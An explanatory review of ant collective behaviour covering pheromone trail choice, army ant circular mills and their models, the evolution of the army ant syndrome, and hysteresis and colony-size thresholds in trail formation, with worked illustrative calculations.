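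### How single ants respond to pheromone

The choice rule describes how a stream of ants divides at a fork, but each ant may not be especially sensitive to the stronger trail. Researchers had fitted the exponent to the colony's final distribution, and different kinds of individual behaviour can produce the same distribution. Other data on Argentine ants, from a corridor instead of a forked bridge, had given an exponent of 4. Perna and colleagues therefore measured the turns that single ants made.

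They starved 12 groups of 1,000 Argentine ant workers for a day, then let each group explore an empty round arena for an hour. The arena was a metre across, with clean paper on the floor and plain white curtains around it to remove landmarks. A camera filmed the ants, and a program extracted about 600,000 short pieces of track, each with two straight steps and the turn between them.

The researchers had no way to measure the pheromone itself. They assumed that each spot had received pheromone in proportion to the number of ants that had walked over it. For every turn, they added up the estimated pheromone within a centimetre of the ant, ahead and to its left (L) and ahead and to its right (R). The size of the turn towards the left was then roughly

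35° × (L − R) / (L + R)

If three quarters of the pheromone is on the left, an ant turns left by an average of about 17°. The angle is the same whether the amounts are 30 and 10 or 300 and 100. This is a form of Weber's law, which says that an animal responds to the relative difference between two stimuli. Ants stopped following this pattern only at very low pheromone levels, which they probably could not detect. Their speed hardly depended on the pheromone, and they seemed to react to what was just in front of them without averaging over the path behind.

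A proportional response seems to correspond to an exponent of 1, which should not make a colony settle on one branch. Perna and colleagues resolve the conflict by following the ant to the fork. As it approaches, the ant makes many small turns, wandering a good deal at random but drifting slightly, on average, towards the side with more pheromone. Its branch then depends only on whether it ends up left or right of the middle. They calculate that, as a result, the share of ants on the stronger side rises steeply with the difference in pheromone, much as it does in the choice rule.

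Their formula also implies that a longer approach to the fork makes the choice steeper. Suppose one side has 75% of the pheromone, and the approach is just long enough for 76% of the ants to end up on that side. If the approach were four times as long, with the same drift and random turning, 92% would. The drift accumulates over the extra distance, while random turns to the left and right partly cancel out. An ant with no random movement would always reach the stronger branch.

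Perna and colleagues simulated ants following the measured rule on a bridge to check that it could produce a collective choice. About 70% of the traffic settled on one branch, a fairly weak case of symmetry breaking. They could not compare this figure directly with results from real bridges, because the measurements came from an open floor and ants on a narrow bridge also follow its edges.

An ant that turns towards places where many others have walked may be responding to pheromone, or it may share their preference for a certain part of the arena. Clean paper and white curtains make a shared preference less likely. The researchers also repeated the analysis assuming that pheromone lost half its strength every 30 minutes, and got nearly the same result.

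These measurements change the explanation for the lock-in but do not cast doubt on the lock-in itself. The colony gets stuck because the fork turns a slight drift in each ant's path into a clear choice, and the ant then marks the branch it has taken. The ants respond in proportion to differences in pheromone and do not exaggerate small ones. The exponent therefore depends partly on the bridge. A wider or shorter approach could give a different value for the same ants, which may be one reason why the corridor experiment gave 4 and the bridge gave 2.

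Evaporation would also have a different effect. Under the choice rule, an old trail attracts a smaller share of ants as it fades. If the long branch fell from 200 marks to 20 and the new branch still had none, the share of ants choosing the long one would drop from 99% to 80%. Under the response that Perna and colleagues measured, fading reduces the pheromone on both sides by the same factor and leaves the relative difference unchanged, so the old trail would keep nearly its full effect until it became too faint to detect.

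A later experiment with another species fits the idea that ants respond to relative differences. In *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants* (2016), I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues offered 20 colonies of Pharaoh ants two identical feeders at the ends of a Y-shaped bridge. Over an hour, the colonies clearly favoured one branch in 7 of 20 trials with a 0.1 molar solution, 9 of 20 with 0.5 molar and only 4 of 20 with 1 molar. This does not match the choice rule, under which the extra pheromone these ants lay for richer food should make them more likely to favour one branch.

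The researchers suggest that one more mark can lead a colony to favour one of two faint trails, but makes little relative difference when most ants mark both branches heavily. They found no sign of the crowding that Grüter and colleagues had shown to spread black garden ants between feeders. The support for their explanation is indirect, because they did not measure pheromone on the branches, and Pharaoh ants use several pheromones, including one that repels. Their results do count against the expectation that colonies with the richest food are always the most likely to concentrate on one source.

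### Two equal exits

Ants can crowd onto one route even when it doesn't lead to food. Jeanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Altshuler and colleagues put *Atta insularis*, a leafcutter ant, in a circular arena with two similar exits and added a strong repellent to cause a panic. Over 30 trials, the ants tended to crowd through one exit and use the other much less.

This is symmetry breaking without lock-in, since no better exit opened later. It can still be a collective failure, because ants queuing at a crowded exit might get out sooner through the other one. The ants probably crowded one exit because they copied each other, as the simulated cockroaches did when they gathered in one of two identical shelters. Jeanson and colleagues list the signal that the ants copied as unknown, so it is unclear whether the crowd depended on a chemical, as a foraging trail does, or on direct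 contact between ants.

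## Circular mills tested in the field and in simulation, 1991 to 2017

Army ants in a circular mill may be following the trail underfoot or the ants around them. Similarly, panicking leafcutter ants that crowd through one exit may be following a chemical or copying the ants beside them. Schneirla thought army ants responded to both the trail and other ants, but he could not separate the two effects by watching a mill in the open. Simulations later made this easier because researchers could change the ants' rules or leave out one of the signals.

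Couzin and Franks (2002) write in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* that army ants tend to form mills when a moderate number of them become separated from their colony in a confined space. This happens in laboratories and, in the wild, during exceptionally severe rainstorms. The works they cite on mills include *The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns* (1991), in which Franks, Gomez and colleagues tested a model of how army ant raids organise themselves.

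A storm could plausibly cut ants off by washing away their trail to the others. In Beebe's mill, though, the rain came after the circle had formed, and the ants resumed circling when the rain stopped. Couzin and Franks add that the ants in a mill are disordered at first and then all begin to move in the same direction.

### How a chance majority turns the others round

An ant can stay on a trail by comparing the pheromone on its left and right, but this comparison doesn't show which way to walk. Couzin and Franks built a simulation to find out how the ants could still settle on one direction.

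They took the ants' sizes and speeds from video of raids in Panama by *Eciton burchelli*, the species in Beebe's mill. Each simulated ant is 0.8 centimetres long, with antennae that point forwards at 45° on either side. Fifty times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It detects any other ant within 0.4 centimetres of its centre, or within 1.2 centimetres in a wedge-shaped zone ahead.
2. If there is one, it turns away and brakes, down to a minimum of 2 centimetres a second.
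3. If there is none, it compares the pheromone at the tips of its two antennae, turns towards the stronger side and speeds up towards 13 centimetres a second.
4. It moves forward, with a random error in its heading.

The simulated trail is a straight strip 50 centimetres long. An ant that walks off one end reappears at the other, so the strip is equivalent to a ring. The pheromone on it is set at the start and does not build up or fade.

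The antennae's response to pheromone levels off as the concentration rises. In the model's formula, the response reaches half its full strength at 1% of the maximum concentration that the antennae can register. Doubling the concentration from 1% to 2% raises the response from 0.50 to 0.70, while doubling it from 50% to 100% adds less than 0.01. An ant in the middle of a very strong trail therefore has trouble telling which side has more pheromone. It can drift until it is walking across the trail, and then leave it. Single simulated ants followed the trail farthest at intermediate concentrations, as real ants do in laboratory tests.

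Couzin and Franks measured the group's flow, which is near 0 when movement in the two directions cancels out and near 1 when all the ants go the same way. If 40 of 50 ants go clockwise and 10 go anticlockwise at equal speed, the flow is 0.6. The ants start at random places, facing either way along the trail. By chance, slightly more go one way, and ants going the other way then have more head-on meetings. Repeated meetings force some of them to turn round, which increases the majority. The direction that most ants end up taking is therefore random.

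A majority's lead can grow if ants reverse only after repeated meetings. Every head-on meeting involves one ant from each side, so if a single meeting were enough to reverse an ant, both sides would lose ants at the same rate and the lead would not tend to grow. Suppose instead that 30 ants are going clockwise and 20 anticlockwise, and that an ant reverses only after two meetings close together. Its chance of reversing then depends on the square of the number of ants coming towards it. The 20 anticlockwise ants would reverse at a rate proportional to 20 × 30², or 18,000, and the 30 clockwise ants at a rate proportional to 30 × 20², or 12,000, so the majority would gain three ants for every two it lost. The choice rule for a fork has the same property, since an exponent of 1 preserves a lead and an exponent of 2 can increase it.

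This also helps to explain why the simulated ants agree on a direction only at intermediate turning rates. Two ants running towards each other at 13 centimetres a second cover the last 1.2 centimetres between them in less than a twentieth of a second. An ant that can turn at 200° a second changes its heading by only about 9° in that time, so it needs many meetings to turn round, and meanwhile the slow, crowded ants cause congestion. At 1,000° a second it turns by about 46°, so a few meetings are enough. When ants turn much faster than that, they react so sharply to each neighbour that their headings never line up. The calculation above suggests that one reason may be that a single meeting can then reverse an ant from either side.

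The width of the zone ahead has a similar effect. If the zone is too narrow, ants fail to notice others coming towards them. If it is too wide, they spend much of their time avoiding ants they would probably never have hit. Couzin and Franks used a 90° zone for the rest of their simulations.

The model's ants start on a closed trail that never fades, so the simulation explains how they come to circle in the same direction, but not how the loop forms or what keeps it going. Delsuc, in the passage that the New Statesman reprinted, went further than the model does and took this work to show that a mill forms through direct interactions between individuals.

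### Mills with two-way traffic

Couzin and Franks, citing the 1991 study among others, state that researchers have never observed stable two-way traffic in a circular mill. In ordinary raids, by contrast, most ants head away from the nest at first, but traffic becomes two-way as more of them return with prey.

In the run that Couzin and Franks illustrate, the simulated ants agree on a direction within one minute of simulated time (3,000 steps). Couzin and Franks do not report how long the period of disorder lasts in real mills, so it is unclear whether real ants agree as quickly.

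In the army ant raids that Couzin and Franks filmed, ants leaving the nest mostly used both edges of the trail, while returning ants used the centre. When experimenters make an ant on a raid trail do a U-turn, it soon turns back to its original direction, whether or not it touches other ants. Couzin and Franks conclude that ants on a raid have a sense of direction. They then simulated ants, half of which preferred one direction and half the other. When this preference affected the ants' movement as much as their surroundings did, both streams kept moving. Traffic flowed best if outbound ants turned away more sharply than returning ones when they met. Couzin and Franks had found the same difference in 113 filmed meetings between real ants.

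Ants that kept this sense of direction after losing their colony could form a mill with two lasting streams running in opposite directions. If no such mills exist, lost ants probably either lack a preferred direction or abandon theirs when enough others come towards them. Researchers would have to follow marked ants to find out, because counting 20 ants going each way wouldn't show whether they were the same 20 throughout or a different 20 every minute.

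A mill involves two separate positive feedbacks: one reinforces the trail, and the other reinforces a shared direction, as the majority turns opposing ants round and so grows larger. The trail matters more to the ants' fate than the direction, because ants that circle both ways on a closed trail are just as trapped as ants that all go clockwise. Agreement on direction might still make the trap harder to escape, because fewer head-on meetings would knock ants off the trail.

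The two feedbacks may also run at different speeds. Suppose an army ant trail loses half its strength every two hours, an assumed figure between the two estimates for Argentine ants. With steady marking, the trail would reach only 16% of its final strength in the first half hour and 50% after two hours. In the simulation, ants can settle on a direction within a minute. A group of lost ants could therefore all be going the same way long before the trail is strong enough to hold them, and until then they would depend mostly on following one another.

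### Mills without contact and mills without individual ants

Ants can form a mill without direct contact, at least in a model. Malíčková, Yates and Boďová (2015), in *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones*, simulated ants that can't detect one another. An ant looking for food lays pheromone A and follows pheromone B. Once it finds food, it lays B and follows A until it reaches the nest. Each trail therefore guides ants going the other way.

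The simulated ants are modelled on Pharaoh ants and walk at 8.4 millimetres a second. Each turns 30° towards the antenna that detects more pheromone and also makes random turns, which become smaller on a strong trail. In the standard setup, the nest and the food are 15 centimetres apart and 150 ants travel between them.

Mills sometimes form on this trail without any disturbance. They occur when ants looking for food follow the fresh marks of ants heading home, while some of those heading home follow the marks of ants looking for food. If their paths curve the right way, the two groups lead each other in a loop. This happens mostly near the food when B spreads through the surroundings faster than A. The scent of B is then spread so evenly around the food that it gives little guidance, and a passing ant's recent mark is easier to follow.

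These mills are brief. In one run, a cluster of ants looking for food was circling near it after 750 seconds and had grown by 770 seconds. The cluster broke up at about 778 seconds, and many ants found the food almost at once. Malíčková and colleagues attribute such breakups to random turns or to the decay of the marks.

Their simulated ants could not have circled for a day even if none had strayed. An ant lays pheromone for at most 80 seconds after leaving the nest or the food. Pheromone A lasts 200 seconds and pheromone B lasts 100. If no ant in the loop reached the nest or the food, all marking would stop within 80 seconds, and the last trace would be gone within five minutes. Beebe's ants circled for at least a day, so if a trail kept them circling, they must have kept marking it far longer or laid a chemical that lasted much longer.

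Malíčková and colleagues also argue that ants with only one attractive pheromone could circle until it had all decayed, because each would follow what the others were laying. Their reasoning is sound, but they don't account for how long ants keep marking. A trail can't fade while ants are still renewing it, so how long such a mill lasts may depend more on the supply of pheromone than on its half-life.

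A later model also leaves out individual ants. *Exploring the Ant Mill* (Das, 2017), a student research paper from a programme at MIT, treats a mill as a swirling fluid. Three equations describe the density of ants at each point, the concentration of pheromone and the ants' average velocity. The model needs ants to be attracted to pheromone and to tend to keep moving in the same direction.

With attraction alone, the ants would all head for the place with the most pheromone. With momentum alone, they would walk off in straight lines. A mill needs the two to balance at every distance r from the centre:

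v² / r = b × (how steeply the pheromone falls off with distance)

Here v is the speed around the circle, and b is how strongly pheromone changes the ants' velocity. The left side is the acceleration needed to move in a circle. Das had first tried a more detailed model that tracked the density of ants at every position and in every direction of travel. Its equations were linear, meaning that separate effects add up, and they had no solution that resembled a mill.

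The equation contains only the square of the speed, so clockwise and anticlockwise mills are equally valid solutions. It can't represent a mill in which ants travel in both directions, because each point has a single average velocity and two equal streams would average to zero. The equation therefore excludes disagreement among the ants, which Couzin and Franks had set out to explain.

Das also claims to have shown numerically that the mill is stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances, but the calculation doesn't establish this. A certain matrix has a norm greater than 1, which shows that at least one kind of disturbance shrinks, but a stable mill requires every kind to shrink.

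In these equations, random movement always spreads the ants outwards a little faster than pheromone draws them back in, so the circular solution lasts only if ants keep entering at the inner edge and leaving at the outer one. If the number of ants is fixed and none can cross the edges, the only steady state of this kind has the same density everywhere, with no difference in pheromone to make the ants turn. The paper shows that attraction and momentum can combine to produce circular motion, but it is weak evidence that they can hold a closed group of ants together.

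| Model | What keeps ants on the circle | How they settle on a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Couzin and Franks | A closed trail that never fades | Ants turn away from those coming towards them |
| Malíčková and colleagues | Two groups of ants, each following the marks of the other | No separate rule |
| Das | Attraction to pheromone, balanced by momentum | Either direction works |

None of these models reproduces a long mill from beginning to end. A model that did would need simulated ants that start without a closed trail, lay one as they walk, respond to contact and can also wander off. The model of Malíčková and colleagues comes closest to explaining how a loop can start, although its ants circle beside food on a working trail and are not cut off from their colony. A complete model would also need a measurement of how often real army ants keep marking a trail when they reach neither prey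 nor nest.

### Why evolution has not removed mills

Trapped ants can die, so natural selection might be expected to favour ants that notice they are going in circles. Delsuc looked to the army ants' family tree to explain why this ability seems not to have evolved. Army ants hunt in large groups without sending out scouts, move their colonies often, and have wingless queens, a set of traits that biologists call the army ant syndrome. A family tree published in 2003, based on four genes and the ants' anatomy, suggested that all living army ants inherited these traits from a single ancestor in the mid-Cretaceous. No known species had lost any of them.

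Delsuc drew from this tree a new explanation of how mills originated. If the traits evolved together and no descendant ever lost one, mills may be a harmful side effect of the whole set. A single lineage would have come to depend on mass raids early on and passed the risk of mills to every species descended from it.

Later trees support the single origin less well. *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (Brady, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) compared 11 genes from 73 kinds of army ants and close relatives. One statistical method gave a probability of at least 99% that army ants form a single group. Another rebuilt the tree many times from random samples of the same data, and the group appeared in only 53% or 71% of the trees, depending on the model of how genes change. The support nearly vanished when the researchers left out the fastest-changing positions in the genes. They warn that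 the high probability may be an artefact, but no alternative tree was consistently well supported either.

Borowiec (2019), in *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*, used far more data and reached a firmer conclusion. Most analyses of 2,166 stretches of DNA strongly supported separate origins of the army ant syndrome in the Old World and the New World. Borowiec cautions that some of the relationships depend on the method, although removing data that fitted the methods' assumptions poorly reduced the conflict.

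If the army ant syndrome evolved twice, that would weaken the part of Delsuc's explanation that relies on one ancestor. It would also mean that hunting in huge groups is probably a good way for some ants to live, and mills may follow from how such groups coordinate. The army ants that Wheeler, Beebe and Schneirla described circling were all from the Americas, so we can't tell from them whether the African and Asian species run the same risk. If those species also form mills, and evolved mass raids separately from the American ones, a shared ancestor can't be the reason.

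The idea that army ants are stuck with the syndrome has held up better. Brady and colleagues still knew of no army ant lineage that had lost it. Their foraging can evolve, however. In *A molecular phylogeny of Dorylus army ants*, Kronauer, Schöning and colleagues (2007) found that this Old World group first hunted underground. Some of its descendants moved into the leaf litter, and from there one lineage came to hunt on the surface and another went back underground. Selection has evidently been able to change where these ants hunt, so a general inability to change can't by itself explain why mass raids have persisted.

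Couzin and Franks point to a likely reason, that the rules behind a mill are useful on an ordinary day. They think the tendency to settle on a common direction in a mill probably reflects the way a colony chooses the direction of a raid. They also observe that army ants weave very little on a trail, which suggests that the ants make few errors in following it. This accuracy benefits ants that depend on pheromone to stay with the swarm. Occasional errors can lead lost ants to new food, but this benefit may matter mainly in species that don't raid in swarms. Accuracy is a disadvantage on a closed trail because fewer ants stray, and both Fabre's caterpillars and Beebe's ants escaped only after a few had strayed.

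Ants' sense of direction on a raid may not help them in a mill. It seems to keep an ant heading out or home along a trail, but it doesn't necessarily let the ant detect that the trail is a loop.

As with occasionally getting stuck on a poor trail, rare mills may harm a colony less than a rule that prevents them. An *E. burchelli* colony can send out 200,000 foragers and bring back more than 30,000 prey items in one raid. If a storm trapped 2,000 foragers in a mill and killed them, the colony would be short 1% of its foragers until new workers replaced them. A rule that prevented mills but made every raid 1% less productive would lose the colony about 300 prey items per raid, whatever the weather. If such storms are rare, the colony does better with the rule that allows mills.

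The conclusion depends on two invented figures, the 2,000 deaths and the 1%. A mill that caught most of a small colony, or the queen, would do far more harm. The family trees can't settle the question, because the harm depends on how often mills form in the wild and how many foragers they kill.

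## Two stable states and hysteresis in ant foraging, 1999 to 2001

Ants in a mill and ants on a long path to food maintain their trail by walking on it, so how strongly it attracts them depends on their number. In *Emerging patterns and food recruitment in ants*, Nicolis and Deneubourg (1999) analysed this with a model in which any number of trails compete for the same ants. They mapped the model's steady states, in which the share of ants on each trail stays constant. In the model, a colony could end up favouring one food source or a group of sources. The pattern depended on conditions outside the nest and could change even if individual ants behaved the same way.

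Two years later, Beekman and colleagues used Pharaoh's ants to test a related idea, that a colony of the right size can maintain a trail it would struggle to start.

### Two equal trails

The model starts from the choice rule that Deneubourg and colleagues fitted to ants on a bridge. It adds that ants mark the trail they choose, and that a fixed share of the pheromone on each trail evaporates every minute. For two trails with strengths A and B, the strength of the first changes each minute by

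marks laid per minute × P(A) − evaporation rate × A

and the second follows the same equation with B in place of A.

Let a be the strength that a trail would reach if every ant used it. It equals the marks laid per minute divided by the evaporation rate. If ants lay 2 marks a minute and 2% of the marks evaporate each minute, a is 100, because at that strength evaporation also removes 2 marks a minute. The two trails stop changing when

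A = a × P(A) and B = a × P(B)

Every ant takes one trail or the other, so A and B add up to a.

With the exponent n at 2, dividing the first equation by the second gives A/B = (k + A)² / (k + B)². Multiplying this out leaves

(A − B)(AB − k²) = 0

Either the trails are equally strong, or their strengths multiply to k². Two numbers that add up to a have their largest product, a²/4, when they are equal. An uneven steady state therefore exists only if a²/4 is greater than k², so a must exceed 2k.

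The even split becomes unstable at the same point. For Argentine ants k is 20, so the threshold is 40. Suppose a is 30 and chance has changed the trail strengths from 15 each to 16 and 14. Under the choice rule, 52.9% of the ants take the stronger trail, which maintains a strength of only 15.9, so the difference shrinks. Now suppose a is 60 and the strengths are 31 and 29. The stronger trail attracts 52% of the ants, which maintains a strength of 31.2, so the difference grows. It stops growing when 87% of the ants use the stronger trail and the strengths are about 52.4 and 7.6, which add up to 60 and multiply to 400, the square of k.

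These figures, like those below for competing trails, illustrate how the model works. They come from solving it with chosen values, not from measurements.

The threshold is low for a busy bridge. If each ant leaves one mark and pheromone has a half-life of 30 minutes, a passes 40 when a little under one ant a minute crosses the bridge. With a half-life of four hours, seven ants an hour would be enough. An even split on a busy bridge should therefore not last, unless something other than pheromone spreads the ants out.

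Stability also depends on the exponent n. An even split between two trails is stable while a is below 2k/(n − 1), so when n is 1 it is stable at any level of traffic. Honeybees seem to be close to this case. Lanan and colleagues explain that a forager in the hive doesn't compare dancers advertising different flower patches, so her response to recruitment is roughly linear. They know of no report of symmetry breaking in foraging honeybees.

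More food sources raise the threshold. When n is 2, an even split among four equal trails is stable until a exceeds 4k, which is 80 for Argentine ants. The same number of ants following the same rule could therefore concentrate on one feeder when there are two but spread out evenly when there are four.

This helps explain an odd result in Lanan and colleagues' simulations. When k was 2 or 20, extra foragers made colonies use the food patches less evenly, as the threshold would suggest, but when k was 0 and the exponent was above 1, they made colonies use the patches more evenly. When k is 0, there is no threshold for extra ants to help the colony cross. The unevenness in small colonies may partly reflect chance, since a short run of similar choices matters more when few ants are out.

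A threshold can appear in a model without fitting an exponent to bridge data. Perna and colleagues inferred the response from single ants' turns and put it into a similar pair of equations for a two-branched bridge. The even split was again stable when few ants crossed. At a critical level of traffic it became unstable, and two uneven states replaced it, one favouring each branch.

### How much stronger a rival trail has to be

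Lock-in involves two unequal trails, one of which has a head start. Suppose an established trail would have a strength of 100 if every ant used it, and a new trail would have a strength of 150, perhaps because it leads to richer food and ants mark it more on each trip. If neither trail had any pheromone at the start, the colony would settle on the new one. With the old trail already in place, about 94% of the ants stay on it, giving it a strength of about 94 and the new trail a strength of only 9.

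In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher slowly enriches the food at the end of the rival trail and then slowly dilutes it. The table shows the share of ants on the old trail at several points during enrichment and dilution.

| Strength the rival would reach with every ant | Ants on old trail as rival improves | Ants on old trail as rival gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 96% | 96% |
| 80 | 96% | 9% |
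| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 150 | 94% | 2% |
| 170 | 1% | 1% |

As the rival trail improves, few ants move to it at first. Even when it could reach 166, about 90% of the ants are still on the old trail. At about 167 that state disappears, and nearly all the ants move to the rival. If the experimenter then dilutes the food, they stay there even when the rival is noticeably worse than the old trail. The colony returns to the old trail only when the rival falls below about 74, again almost all at once.

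On a graph, the journeys up and down follow different lines and form a loop, a pattern called hysteresis. At any strength between 74 and 167, the colony has two stable states, and nobody could predict which one it is in without knowing its history.

A third, unstable steady state lies between these two. With the rival at 150, the trails also balance when the old one holds 80 marks and the rival 30, but a few extra marks on either trail shift the colony to that trail. A colony on the old trail can therefore escape without any change in the food if enough ants happen to try the rival at about the same time.

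The more foragers there are, the stronger the rival must be before the colony switches. With half as many foragers, the old trail could reach only 50, and the colony switches when the rival is about 7% stronger. With twice as many, the old trail could reach 200, and the rival has to be nearly three times as strong. The ants follow the same rule in every case, but more traffic strengthens the old trail relative to k, the attraction of an unmarked path, so fewer ants try the alternative.

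This may reconcile the model with the one by Manoj and Prasath, in which a colony got stuck on the longer of two branches only if they were almost the same length. The present model would predict the same for a colony whose traffic is not far above the threshold.

Unlike real ants, the simulated ants in this calculation don't remember where they fed, never turn back, and don't respond to crowding at the feeder. The total traffic stays fixed, so the colony always has some trail. A colony also need not settle into a steady state, as the turtle ant model showed. Valentine and colleagues proved that traffic in that model always settles if pheromone has no effect on the ants.

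### Colonies too small to keep a trail

Comparisons between species suggest that a colony with very few foragers may have no trail to get stuck on. According to Planqué, van den Berg and Franks (2010), in *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants*, species with very small colonies tend to forage alone, species with small or medium colonies tend to lead nestmates to food, and species with larger colonies tend to use pheromone trails. The correlation is loose, and species differ in many ways besides colony size. Beekman and colleagues instead varied colony size within one species that lays trails.

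Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, sets out their model. The number of ants at a feeder is x, the size of the colony is N, and x changes at the rate

dx/dt = (α + βx)(N − x) − sx / (s + x)

The first part covers ants arriving. Each of the N − x ants that are elsewhere finds the feeder by chance at a rate α, or by following the trail at a rate βx, which rises with the number of ants already feeding. The second part covers ants that lose the trail. Each ant loses it at a rate s/(s + x), so ants lose it less often when many others are renewing it. (Myers prints a minus sign before βx, but the steady states he derives require a plus.)

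Colony size affects whether a trail survives. Suppose, in round numbers, that α is 0.005 per minute, β is 0.0002 and s is 10. In a colony of 700 with 20 ants at the feeder, 6.1 ants arrive each minute and 6.7 leave, so the trail fades. With 40 ants at the feeder, 8.6 arrive and 8.0 leave, so it grows. In a colony of 300 with 40 ants at the feeder, 8.0 still leave each minute but only 3.4 arrive, so the colony would lose its trail even after a good start.

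With these values, the only stable state has few ants at the feeder in colonies of fewer than about 410 ants, and many in colonies of more than about 770. Between those sizes, both states are stable, and the outcome depends on how many ants reach the feeder early. In the state with many ants, almost the whole colony would end up at the feeder, but real numbers would be far lower because most ants in a nest are not foraging.

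The range with two stable states depends on how hard the food is to find. If α were five times as high, the range would disappear, and the number of ants at the feeder would rise smoothly with colony size. This fits the report by Beekman and colleagues, who limit their claim of a sudden transition with hysteresis to food that ants have difficulty locating. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order phase transition, and the usual example is freezing water.

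### The test on Pharaoh's ants

Beekman and colleagues kept each colony in a nest box inside a larger plastic box. They put a feeder of sugar solution 50 centimetres from the nest and counted the ants there at fixed intervals. They estimated α from a control without a feeder.

In colonies of fewer than 600 ants, the number at the feeder did not increase. Above 600, it tended to rise with colony size, but some of the larger colonies failed to form a trail. These results show that size matters, as expected if small colonies can't lay pheromone as fast as it evaporates, but they don't show that any colony has two stable states. Myers points out that colonies of the same size may contain different proportions of foragers, which alone could explain why some form a trail and others do not.

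In the second experiment, Beekman and colleagues varied the starting conditions. They placed the feeder right next to the nest in colonies of 300 and 700 ants until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it to the usual distance and counted as before. A colony with only one stable state should end up in it with or without this help, while a colony with two could stay in the state with a trail.

The colonies of 300 showed no significant increase at the feeder, with or without help. In the colonies of 700, the average increase was 4.6 ants with help and 2.6 without. Myers gives a margin of ±3.3 for both.

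That is a modest difference compared with the spread. If 3.3 is the standard deviation and the counts follow a bell curve, a helped colony picked at random would have a larger increase than an unhelped one only about two-thirds of the time. Beekman and colleagues would have needed about 22 trials of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test of whether chance could explain it. If 3.3 is the standard error, chance could easily explain the difference. Myers does not say which it is and refers readers to the original paper for the statistics.

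The averages also don't show whether the trials fell into two groups, which would be the most important evidence for two stable states. With two stable states, some trials should have almost no ants at the feeder and others a clear trail, and a head start would change how often a colony ends up with a trail. If the head start merely added two ants to every trial, the average would rise by the same amount without any second state.

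Another possibility is that the trail had not faded yet. I'Anson Price and colleagues note that one of the pheromones that attract Pharaoh's ants to a trail is long-lived. Ants that had fed beside the nest may also have kept searching for the feeder after it moved. The colonies of 300 are evidence against both explanations, because they had the same help and did not keep an advantage. But a colony of 300 has fewer ants to lay the pheromone and search for the feeder, so the comparison does not entirely rule out either.

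Beekman and colleagues presented their results as the first experimental evidence of such a transition. The size threshold has good support, and the dependence on starting conditions matches their model's prediction. The evidence for a full hysteresis loop is weaker, because they compared two starting points at a fixed colony size. An experimenter could trace the loop by adding ants to a colony until it formed a trail, then removing them a few at a time to see whether the trail survived below the size at which it had formed.

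Models suggest that ants without pheromone trails could show the same effect. Udiani (2015) modelled harvester ants, which rely on contact between foragers, and checked the model against data from these ants. For some colonies in the model, foraging continues only if each successful forager brings out more than one other on average. For others, under a range of conditions, foraging may continue or die out depending on how many ants are already out and how many are waiting inside. Models of honeybee colonies that lose foragers too fast also contain a population threshold, although there the bees' survival is at stake, not just a trail.

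### Larger groups

The size at which a group starts to favour one option varies with the task, even within a species. Jeanson and colleagues describe experiments in which 50 German cockroaches divided evenly between two food sources, while 200 mostly fed at one. Only 20 cockroaches were needed for a group to favour one of two shelters. A species can also avoid a fixed minimum by adjusting its rule to group size. Colonies of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* commit to a new nest when enough workers have gathered there, and smaller colonies require fewer workers. Colonies of fewer than 50 workers can therefore agree on a nest.

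Growth can eventually reverse the effect. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes what happens when a bridge leads to two food sources and the flow of ants increases. The ants choose at random at first, then form a trail to one source, and finally use both because the first has become crowded. Crowding also helps a colony shift its foraging when conditions change, as Grüter and colleagues found in black garden ants.

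*Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making* (Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which the return to an even split does not require crowding. The pool of uncommitted individuals is limited, and recruitment slows as the pool empties. Very large groups then have enough members to sustain both options. The model also assumes that the popularity of one option does not affect the attraction of the other, whereas in the choice rule for ants at a fork it does.

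Zabzina and colleagues tested the model on slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads out as a network of tubes. The smallest specimens of a Japanese strain fed at only one of two identical food sources in 95% of trials, and the largest did so in 54%. The largest specimens of an Australian strain fed at both in 75% of trials. The model accounted for most of the variation. Slime moulds are very different from ant colonies, but the researchers predict the same pattern for ants if two feeders stand in an open arena, where ants don't have to compare trails directly at a fork.

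### Why chance frees small groups

The equations for two trails describe averages. In a real colony each ant chooses one trail, and by chance these choices may favour the weaker trail for a while. *Optimality of collective choices*, by Nicolis, Detrain and colleagues, develops a version of the theory that includes such fluctuations.

In the earlier example of a colony on the old trail when its rival could reach 150, about one ant in 16 tries the rival. The colony would switch if about one in five did so for long enough. We can simplify by assuming that the colony switches whenever at least a fifth of its ants choose the rival in the time old marks take to fade, and that each ant's odds are the same in groups of every size.

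If 10 ants choose in that time, two must take the rival, and the chance of this is about 1 in 8. If 20 ants choose, four must take it, and the chance falls to 1 in 30. For 50 ants it is about 1 in 1,100, and for 100 ants about 1 in 300,000. If marks take 40 minutes to fade, the group of 10 would typically switch within hours, while the group of 100 would take more than 20 years.

The difference is so large because the number of ants that must stray together rises in proportion to group size, while random variation in the number that do stray rises only with the square root of group size. In a group four times as large, four times as many ants must stray, but the usual variation only doubles. The time until an escape therefore grows roughly exponentially with group size. The calculation also understates the advantage of small groups on a trail, because it holds each ant's odds of straying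 constant. In the model, each ant is less likely to try the rival as traffic increases, which makes an escape even less likely in a larger colony.

Random fluctuations in a trail depend on the number of separate marks, which can be smaller than the number of ants. If three in ten ants leave a mark, about the share Gerbier saw among Argentine ants heading to food, the marks of 100 ants fluctuate roughly like those of 30 ants that all leave one. The effect would be similar if a few ants marked much more heavily than the rest.

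None of this applies to disturbances that affect all the ants at once. A storm that washed away both trails would free a colony of any size from the worse one, because the ants would start again on unmarked ground and tend to settle on the better trail. Averaging across many ants cancels out individual errors, but it doesn't offset the loss of trails they all share.

Errors can also help a large colony if they are frequent enough to shift the average. If one ant in ten ignores the pheromone and picks a trail at random, the established trail in the two-trail model gives way when the rival passes about 124, compared with 167 when all the ants follow the rule. This doesn't depend on a lucky coincidence, so it works in a colony of any size. But even when the colony is on the better trail, these random choices send about one ant in 20 the wrong way.

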